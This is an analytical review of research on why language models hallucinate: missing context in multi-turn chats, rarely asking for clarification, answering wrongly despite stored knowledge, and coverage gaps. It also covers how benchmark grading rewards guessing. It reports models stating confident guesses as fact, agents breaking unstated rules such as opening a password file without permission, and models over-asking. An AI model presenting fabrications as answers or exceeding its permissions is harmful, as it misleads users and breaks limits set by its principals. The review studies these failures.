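A user can also supply the missing details after the model has started answering, but this works much less well. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes and that the goal is 60.

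The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task. When the models got all the pieces of an instruction as a bulleted list in one message, they scored 95% as well as with the original instruction. When they got at most one piece per turn, their scores fell by 39% on average, even though they could make several attempts. The models' best runs got only a little worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

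By the end of these conversations, the context is no longer weak because it contains every detail, but it also contains the model's earlier guesses. In the math and coding tasks, models scored 31 on average when they made their first attempt at an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the final fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that assumptions in the early answers interfere with later information. This comparison doesn't prove it, because the problems that models answer early may differ from those where they wait.

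Restating all the details in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction, 59 when the details came gradually, and 77 when a final message restated them. An error that starts with weak context can therefore persist after the details are supplied, as something closer to misrouting. Putting the missing detail in a new conversation is a better test for weak context than adding it to the old one. Laban and colleagues give users similar advice.

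### Whether models ask

A model could avoid many of these errors by asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved documents lowered the rate further.

When Su and Cardie instead asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that models often recognize ambiguity without acting on it. That's plausible, but many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of the apparent recognition is a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when asked.

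Newer models don't ask for missing information much more often in ordinary chats. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

Agents vary more in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), agents had a tool for asking the user about incompletely specified office tasks. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its work, and Claude 50%. By then an agent may have based a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

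*PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out requirements when they ask for information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

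### A fault in the prompt or in the reply?

The prompt left the answer open because the user didn't name the museum, but the model still presented a guess as an answer. It could have returned a clarifying question, declined to answer, listed several museums or included its assumption in the answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) finds that some research agents already include their assumptions.

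Models also seem able to behave differently. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports that a single sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims. Kwon and Zou found that restoring the chat template often led models to ask what the user wanted instead of just continuing to write. Zhang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding questions that uncover missing information. It then sought that information on over 88% of vague queries, without asking needless questions when queries were complete. Zhang and colleagues, like Su and Cardie, suspect that ordinary training discourages questions by rewarding direct answers, but neither study tests this directly.

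A model can't reasonably be expected to notice every missing rule. When the AM-Bench tasks omitted their restrictions, agents finished the work 77.5% of the time, but every finished run broke a rule that the request hadn't mentioned. An agent that opens a password file without permission should perhaps have known to ask. In other cases, nothing in the task suggests that a rule exists, so the fault lies mainly with the instructions.

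Asking about everything isn't a good solution either. In *LHAW* (2026), an automated judge rated GPT-5.2's requests for clarification as excessive in 38% of the trials in which it made any. A sensible assistant would ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and otherwise state its assumption and continue. In the case of "the museum", answering "Which one?" takes the user a few seconds.

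## Right answer available, wrong answer given (misrouting)

In misrouting, the model gives a wrong answer even though the knowledge it needs is available, either in its weights or in a document in the prompt.

Misrouting is harder to establish than weak context. Anyone can check whether a prompt names a museum, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model could have given the right date. Most of the studies below score answers produced with greedy decoding, which rules out unlucky sampling as the cause of a wrong answer.

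### Forms of misrouting

In one form of misrouting, the model misreads a clear prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked GPT-4o how likely a cat is to be alive if someone puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and then opens it. The model correctly answered 0%. When a longer prompt listed the contents of the box, starting with "a dead cat", the model answered 50%, which is the usual answer to the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. Both prompts contain enough information to answer the question, and the first answer is evidence that the model could answer it correctly, so this is a clear example, though only a single case.

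In another form, the user supplies a document, but the model answers from a stored association instead. For example, a leaflet gives Tarnley's date as 1924, but the model writes 1911 because it associates that year with museums. The NQ-Swap benchmark tests for this by replacing the real answer in a document with a different name. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat gave the document's answer 8.5% of the time, and Mistral-7B 12.6%. On the proverb part of MemoTrap, which asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings, the two models scored 29% and 31%.

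These are small models from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. The scoring also required an exact match, and a miss could have causes other than a stored association. A model that ignores an altered document may be right about the world, but it has still failed at the task if the user asked what the document contains.

In the third form, the model has the correct answer in its weights but gives a competing one. When Simhi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland, it answered "polar bear", but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Korun tries to describe this kind of error geometrically as wrong-well convergence.

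### Knowledge overshadowing

A model may give a wrong answer because the training data contains that answer more often than the right one. Zhang and colleagues call this "knowledge overshadowing". In their example, a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea and the model names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" influences the answer more than "singer" does. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) calls the common fact "dominant knowledge", the rarer one "subordinate knowledge", and the material they share "background knowledge".

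*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that removes the word that seems to have had no effect and checks whether the probabilities of the possible answers change. For example, Qwen-Chat named Yoshua Bengio when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. If the probabilities stay about the same without "African", the rest of the question has overshadowed that word.

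To study the effect under control, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their tokens but had a few distinctive ones and different answers. One version appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The team measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, then divided that by how often it gave the common answer to the common prompt. This ratio, *R*, grew with the logarithm of the relative frequency *P*:

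$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, every doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*. The same pattern held when the shared part of the prompt got longer relative to the distinctive part, which fits the dead-cat example. It also held for model size, so overshadowing was more common in larger models. The fitted curves predicted error rates in separately fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

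Overshadowing isn't always misrouting, though. A model that never stored the rarer fact would also give the common answer, and that would be a coverage gap. The fine-tuning and training experiments don't separate the two, but the team's correction method, CoDA, provides some evidence. It computes the answer probabilities with and without the overshadowed words, and favors answers that those words make more likely:

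$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the words})$$

Suppose a model gives 1911 a probability of 0.5 and 1924 a probability of 0.3 when the prompt names Tarnley. Without the name, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05. Naming Tarnley makes 1924 six times as likely and 1911 slightly less likely, so the method picks 1924.

On an artificial test of overshadowing, CoDA raised Llama-2-7B-chat's score from 21% to 47% and Mistral-7B's from 22% to 50%. CoDA uses no extra training or outside information, so the models probably already contained the answers it recovered. The remaining errors could be of either type.

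### Six answers to one question

Simhi and colleagues (2024) test more directly whether a model has the answer. Their method, WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge), builds a separate dataset for each model in two steps.

The first step checks whether the model knows the answer. The model sees three worked examples, then a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, and responds six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. If all six responses contain the correct answer, the question counts as high-knowledge. If none do, the error is HK-, a hallucination without the needed knowledge.

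The second step changes the prompt and asks the high-knowledge questions again. If the greedy answer is now wrong, the error is HK+. The team used four kinds of prompt, from mild to strong:

- **Truthful** prompts tell the model to be accurate.
- **Persona** prompts ask for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother.
- The **Alice-Bob** prompt describes a weak student who only needs to pass a hard test, and contains typos.
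- **Snowballing** prompts start with three wrong answers to other questions, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

The snowballing prompts could produce strange errors. Gemma-2-9B correctly gave Bathsheba as Solomon's mother in the neutral setting but gave Mary under a snowballing prompt. It gave Roy Keane instead of Bryan Robson as Manchester United's longest-serving captain in both settings, so that error is HK-.

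The researchers then tried to correct both kinds of error by adding one more instruction telling the model to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. The table gives the ranges across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The last two columns cover both datasets.

| Prompt | HK+ on TriviaQA (% of high-knowledge questions) | HK+ on Natural Questions (%) | HK+ errors fixed (%) | HK- errors fixed (%) |
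|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 | 16.6–34.2 | 1.6–2.4 |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 | 21.4–35.2 | 1.6–3.2 |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 | 16.6–28.0 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 | 9.0–51.0 | 1.2–2.8 |

HK+ errors made up 4% to 24% of high-knowledge cases. The added instruction fixed 9% to 51% of HK+ errors but only 0.8% to 3.2% of HK- errors, which supports treating the two types differently.

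Part of this gap results from how the labels are defined. The model had answered every HK+ question correctly six times before a change of prompt produced an error, so another change will sometimes restore the right answer, while HK- questions have no earlier right answer to restore.

In the truthful setting, the prompts were paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", and the correcting instruction begins with the same words. Adding this near-copy still fixed 17% to 34% of the errors. In these cases, the right and wrong answers were probably so close in likelihood that almost any change to the prompt could change which one the model gave. The truthful prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the instruction itself may not have caused the errors.

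### What the labels leave out

WACK leaves out questions that the model answers correctly on only some of the six tries. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used the same six-answer test in *HACK* and found that only 3% to 5% of questions fell in this middle range. But a model's answers visibly vary on these questions, so they may include some of the most ordinary misrouting. Leaving them out also makes the two types look easier to separate than they would be in everyday use.

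The group's size also depends on the settings. Five samples at a low temperature give a model little opportunity to vary its answers. Simhi and colleagues tried other temperatures, numbers of answers and prompt formats on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and pairs of configurations agreed on about 93% of the labels on average.

Six wrong answers are weaker evidence of what the model knows than six right ones, because they could come from a fact the model never stored or from what Calderon and colleagues call a recall failure. HK- therefore mixes these two cases, whereas in HK+ the model has at least shown that it can produce the answer.

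Scoring errors also make the HK+ rates approximate. The method looks for the exact reference answer within five tokens, so it can mark a correct synonym as wrong. In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 supposed hallucinations found one that was essentially correct. A related study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), applied stricter filters for synonyms, near-matches and missing answers, which removed 10% to 45% of the candidate errors. The paper describes these filters as very harsh, so many of the removed cases may have been real errors.

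### What the probes could read

Simhi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to separate HK+ errors, HK- errors and correct answers. They used up to 1,000 examples of each and read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Accuracy at the highest layer was 60% to 70% in the snowballing setting and around 50% in the milder settings, compared with 33% for guessing.

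The probe had three labels to choose from, so beating the 33% expected from guessing doesn't prove that it can recognize misrouting. A probe that separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but guessed the type of each error, would score 67%. The team reports similar trends when the probe only had to separate HK+ from HK-, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain some information about the type of error.

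Probes trained in one setting kept most of their accuracy in another. For example, probes trained on snowballing errors lost an average of 5 percentage points of accuracy at the 15th layer when tested on the Alice-Bob prompt. So HK+ errors from different prompts may have something in common, although this test only measured how well the probes separated them from correct answers.

The questions that led to these errors varied a lot between models. Overlap here means the number of questions on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one list. For high-knowledge questions, the overlap was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For HK+ errors on questions that both models could answer, it was only 0.1 to 0.36. A single list of questions that cause misrouting would therefore be of little use, since each model needs its own.

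### Steering toward the stored answer

*HACK* repeats the comparison under more natural conditions. Simhi and colleagues wrote prompts that resemble ordinary requests for help, and human annotators rated them as neutral. HK+ errors still occurred on 4% to 11% of high-knowledge questions, so they don't depend on tricks like wrong examples. Errors in real conversations may have other triggers, though, since these prompts didn't come from real users.

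The team then used steering, which changes the network's internal numbers while it generates an answer. They averaged the internal vectors for correct answers (*F*) and for hallucinations (*H*), and added the difference to the current vector *E*:

$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H)$$

The constant α sets the strength of the steering. Steering moves the computation toward the pattern typical of correct answers but doesn't supply any facts, so it should rarely help if the fact is missing from the weights.

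On TriviaQA, steering fixed 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK- errors. This difference is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than the difference with prompting, and most HK+ errors remained. The corrected HK- errors could be lucky guesses, but some probably involved facts that the model had stored but failed to produce in six tries.

### Certain and wrong

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tests whether models always give misrouted answers with low certainty. If they did, a developer could catch these errors by having the model decline to answer whenever its probabilities were low. Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that a model made with high certainty after passing the six-answer test, and called them CHOKE (Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence).

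The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is calculated by grouping sampled answers by meaning, and it is low when most of the probability is on one meaning. For each measure, the researchers chose the cutoff that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the cutoff.

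"Certain" overstates the model's confidence in some of these cases. For Mistral in one setting, the cutoff was a first-token probability of 0.5, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.55 would count as certain. But the low cutoff doesn't account for all of these cases, because about 20% of the errors by the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which was trained further to follow requests, had a probability of at least 0.9.

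High-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. The researchers compared the errors from two prompts and found that 18% to 36% of the high-certainty ones, as judged by first-token probability, appeared under both, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. This is good evidence that these errors are not pure noise, though one would expect a wrong answer with a large probability lead to survive a change of wording more often than one with a small lead.

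*HACK* later renamed these cases "certainty misalignment" and placed them in a wider scheme:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge (HK-) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

In that study, certainty misalignment made up 9% to 43% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on these errors, almost by definition, because the model is certain when it makes them. Probes on hidden states did better, and improved a little more when Simhi and colleagues added extra examples of high-certainty errors to a probe's training data.

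A model's confidence in a wrong answer therefore doesn't show which type of failure produced the answer. The model can assign a probability of 0.9 to the Fellgate date whether or not it has learned Tarnley's date.

### Counting probability on the right answer

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities at the moment of the error, whereas asking a question repeatedly shows what a model can produce on other occasions. They tested Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 short questions each and looked at the first token of the answer, which they call the commitment step.

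The same answer can start in several ways, and greedy decoding treats each as a separate competitor. Yeom and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the answer. Their name for this total is semantic probability mass. In simplified notation, the mass *M* of an answer *c* is

$$M(c) = \sum_{w \in F(c)} p(w \mid \text{question and output so far})$$

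Here *c* could be a particular building, and *F*(*c*) is the set of first tokens that can begin its accepted names.

In the paper's main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave tokens that could begin this answer a total probability of 0.501, made up of 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C", 0.115 for "St" and a small contribution from other forms. Because this probability was split across several tokens, the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.312, and greedy decoding started a wrong answer.

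Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the correct answer's mass is at least 0.2. These were the results for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Commitment failures (% of errors) | Failures with a wrong first token (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.0 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 24.6 | 26 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4 | 32 | 6.0 |
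| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4 | 41 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 | 28 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 33 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 47 | 10.2 |

The rate of commitment failures rises with model size in both families. This is partly because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds, but the number of commitment failures also grew, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest. The rise remained at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4.

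The paper's subtitle concludes that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer". That is a stronger claim than these figures support.

### Whose Adam?

The measure uses only the probability of an answer's first token, and different answers can start with the same token. Suppose the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" counts toward Adam Smith, even if the model would almost always write "Levine" next. If "Adam" has a probability of 0.6 and "Smith" then has a probability of 0.05, the full name has a probability of 0.03, but the measure gives 0.6.

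Yeom and colleagues' own mathematics contains this problem. They prove that the measure differs from the model's actual probability for an answer by at most

$$(1 - \gamma_c) + (K - 1)\epsilon$$

Here γ<sub>c</sub> is the chance that the answer begins with a token on the list if the model is heading toward that answer. *K* is the number of candidate answers, and ε is the highest chance that a competing answer begins with a listed token. "Adam Levine" always begins with "Adam", so ε is 1 and the bound is at least 1. The bound is therefore uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

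About 80% of commitment failures are open to this objection, because the model's first token was on the list and the answer went wrong later. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, the second token also fitted an accepted answer in 77% to 83% of these cases. The paper's examples include "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. It is puzzling that this counts as an error, because the scoring rule checks for a match with an accepted answer and the response contains one. Some of the other cases may be correct answers in a form the dataset doesn't list, which would also start with the right tokens but count as errors.

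The stricter class contains only failures in which the first token was not on the list, as in the Saint Basil's example. It accounts for 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors. This excludes cases like Adam Levine, but a first token can still fit more than one name. Some of the 0.244 on "Saint" could belong to Saint Isaac's Cathedral, and a token as short as "C" could begin many names.

### The likely reply

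Yeom and colleagues could reasonably reply that they never claimed the measure perfectly captures what a model knows. They acknowledge that first-token mass can't separate belief in an answer from commitment to a longer phrase, and they use the stricter class for their closer analysis. That class also grows with model size, roughly doubling in Qwen and tripling in Llama. They also found that the measure predicts accuracy well. Answers were more often correct when the mass was higher, and the average gap between mass and accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points for seven instruction-tuned models. This relationship should be much weaker if shared first tokens accounted for most of the mass.

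This is a fair defence of the measure as a rough guide, but it weakens the claim about knowledge. If a mass of 0.3 means that the model is right about 30% of the time, its errors the other 70% of the time are what one would expect from partial knowledge. A person who thinks an answer is 30% likely and gives a different one hasn't failed to use something they knew.

The comparison with correct answers has a similar weakness, because the failures had much less total probability on the right answer. For Qwen3.5 9B, an appendix gives average totals of about 0.26 in the stricter failures and 0.79 in correct responses. The most probable token for the correct answer averaged 0.26 and 0.78, respectively. The paper's abstract presents this as a difference in how the probability is spread, with similar total support, but the totals were similar only in that both groups had at least 0.2.

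Splits like the one in the Saint Basil's example are also uncommon in large models. In a typical failure under the stricter definition, Qwen2.5 72B put almost all of the right answer's probability on one token, but gave the wrong token 1.65 times as much. Grouping the different forms of each answer before choosing fixed only 1.8% of these failures in that model and 2.4% in Llama 3.1 70B. In most of the remaining failures, the right answer ranked second at best.

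The evidence from longer answers is inconsistent. The main text reports that when Qwen3.5 9B had to reply in full sentences, its wrong responses had an average mass of 0.77 on the correct answer at the commitment step. An appendix on the same model and type of prompt reports near-zero mass throughout wrong responses. The appendix used only responses with one clear answer, which may explain some of the difference, but the two results lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model had the answer.

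### What instruction tuning changes

Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning. In the stricter failures, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in instruction-tuned Qwen models, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. It stayed around 0.3 in the base models, which hadn't had this training. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* similarly found that Mistral's errors became more confident after instruction tuning.

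Instruction tuning doesn't explain the rate of commitment failures, the share of errors in which the model put probability on the right answer. In Llama's base models, which have no instruction tuning, the rate rose from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a rate of 42% before tuning and 41% after. Some small Qwen base models had rates near zero, but their output usually began with a line break, so the first token wasn't part of the answer. Instruction tuning seems to make wrong choices more decisive, while the rate of commitment failures rises mostly with model size.

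In a combined experiment, researchers could take the errors that Yeom and colleagues call commitment failures and ask those questions again in several wordings to check whether the model reliably gives the right answer. If it does, the original error was misrouting. If the right answer appears only occasionally, the model had a partial association with it, which would be hard to call knowledge.

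## Missing knowledge (coverage gaps)

The simplest explanation for a made-up answer is that the model never had the right one. If neither the prompt nor the weights contain the Tarnley Museum's opening date, any date the model gives is a guess. Knowledge can be missing in several ways that need different fixes.

### Four senses of "missing"

| Sense | Tarnley example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
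| Never in the training data | No page that the model trained on gives the date | A document in the prompt, or broader training data |
| In the data but not stored | One local newsletter gave the date, but the model didn't retain it | A larger model, or more repetitions of the fact |
| Stored but not recallable | The model can finish the newsletter's sentence with "1924" but gets a direct question wrong | Reasoning before answering, or different training after pretraining |
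| New combination of known parts | The model has the dates of Tarnley and Fellgate but gets the number of years between them wrong | Working through the steps |

Only the first two rows are coverage gaps in the strict sense, meaning that the weights lack the fact. The third is a recall failure, but the HK- label covers both.

The fourth row is less clear-cut. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. V3 could presumably spell the word too, so it was missing a step rather than a fact. Counting the letters is harder because the tokenizer cuts the word into D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters.

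Other new combinations can't be worked out. If a famous architect redesigned a famous museum last month, a model that has read about both still has no way to connect them. This is a coverage gap, even though the model knows both names. The distinction matters for Korun's GPT-2 experiments, which use unfamiliar combinations to trigger coverage gaps.

### From judging statements to generating them

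A model that lacks a fact could answer "I don't know", but it may make a false statement instead. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about what comes afterwards. The first is a mathematical proof that assumes the training data contains no false statements. This assumption is unrealistic, but it favors the model, because false data would presumably only add errors.

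The next step is to divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*. For one person's birthday, 364 of the 365 dates are errors, and the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues then define a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The main result links the model's score on this test to the errors it generates:

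$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items it misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of training text those statements make up.

Suppose the model rejects 15% of the valid statements and accepts 5% of the errors, so it misjudges 10% of the test overall.

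- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If the model accepts 5% of all errors, it must generate those errors more than 5% of the time.
- Rejected valid statements make up 15% of the training text. A well-calibrated model therefore spends about 15% of its own probability on statements it rejects.
- Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so all the valid ones together can absorb at most |*V*|/|*E*|, which is 2/364 for birthdays, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of the 15% has to go to errors.

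The model's error rate is therefore at least 20% minus the two small terms, or about 17% if δ is 2%. A calibrated model that can't tell which birthdays are true will generate some false birthdays.

Calibration is the theorem's most important premise. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes an error, so the theorem can't apply to every possible model. But such a model would predict training text very poorly, because people often state birthdays in it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so ordinary pretraining should push δ toward zero. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

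### Facts that appear once

This inequality doesn't predict how often a model misjudges statements. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues get a number from the training data itself. They call a question a singleton if the data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

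$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 0.2. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The paper's introduction rounds this to "at least 20%", which is fair for very large datasets. With a million statements, the minimum drops below 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum.

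Counting singletons is a way to estimate how much the model has never seen, not a claim that models forget what they have seen only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that appear only once in the log, about one in five further sightings should be of a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements are singletons, about a fifth of the next ones will concern someone new.

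A model with a perfect memory of its training data would still make these errors, so the theorem is about facts that were never in the data, the first row of the table. Any errors from forgetting would be additional. A companion result describes an efficient method that stays calibrated with an error rate of about 20% in this example, so the theorem's minimum can't be raised much.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

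After pretraining, developers could teach a model to decline to answer, but they don't fully succeed. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give an honest refusal some credit, but possibly less than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

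They propose putting a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with a probability *q* of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

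Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule. They think special hallucination tests won't be enough, because a model that declines to answer when uncertain would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

### Objections to the argument

The theorem about singletons assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. This is a good assumption for birthdays, but not for many other facts. A model that has never seen Tarnley's opening date may have learned when the town got its railway and its other public buildings, which would let it guess better than chance. The more general inequality still holds for such facts, but it requires the model's score on the Is-It-Valid test, which nobody can calculate directly from the training data.

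Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, drawn by some commentators, that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the way that pretraining encourages. Their theorem applies to models fresh from pretraining, while the chatbots that people use have had much more training.

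For chatbots, the explanation depends on the half about grading, which has less evidence behind it. The mathematics proves that guessing is the best strategy on a test with no penalty for errors, but not that this is why models guess. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often they decline to answer. The paper doesn't include this experiment. Developers might also have other reasons to discourage refusals, such as users finding them annoying.

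Search can reduce the number of gaps, because a model that can look up Tarnley doesn't need to have stored the date. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but they correctly point out that the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't help with errors like miscounted letters.

Another objection is that guessing is sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made much the same complaint about grading, but it distinguished factual questions from work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail can still be worth making. A wrong attempt does little harm if a programmer can run the code and throw away what doesn't work. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, but the case for penalizing wrong answers seems weaker there than for questions about birthdays.

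The framework also leaves out weak context. In one of the paper's examples, a user who means landlines asks about phones, and the model answers about cellphones. The framework defines errors by the prompt and response alone, so this answer doesn't count as one.

### A gap and a guess

A coverage gap causes a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often that happens. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and calculates a hallucination rate:

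$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

The rate varies widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate in November 2026 of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. For a model that failed to answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 18 false answers, and a rate of 4% would mean about one.

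Only Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on accuracy, so Astra's high rate isn't a sign of unusually large knowledge gaps. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 is a clearer example, because it gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more than four times as many false ones. This comparison uses the benchmark's net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes incorrect ones and ignores refusals. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

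A low rate may have a downside, because Carbon may have declined some questions it could have answered. A high rate doesn't prove that knowledge was missing, because the rate measures the tendency to answer when the answer turns out not to be right, whatever the reason. The formula counts misrouted answers the same way as guesses.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that models will keep guessing for as long as the main rankings reward it. Three of the four researchers who wrote it were at OpenAI, and 14 months later the company released a model with a 59% hallucination rate, which is consistent with that prediction.

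At least one ranking has started to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its main intelligence index on Omniscience accuracy and 5% on not hallucinating. If the index simply adds the two, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40 would gain from attempting one more only if it were at least 56% sure of the answer. This threshold is close to a confidence target of 0.5, although accuracy still has twice the weight.

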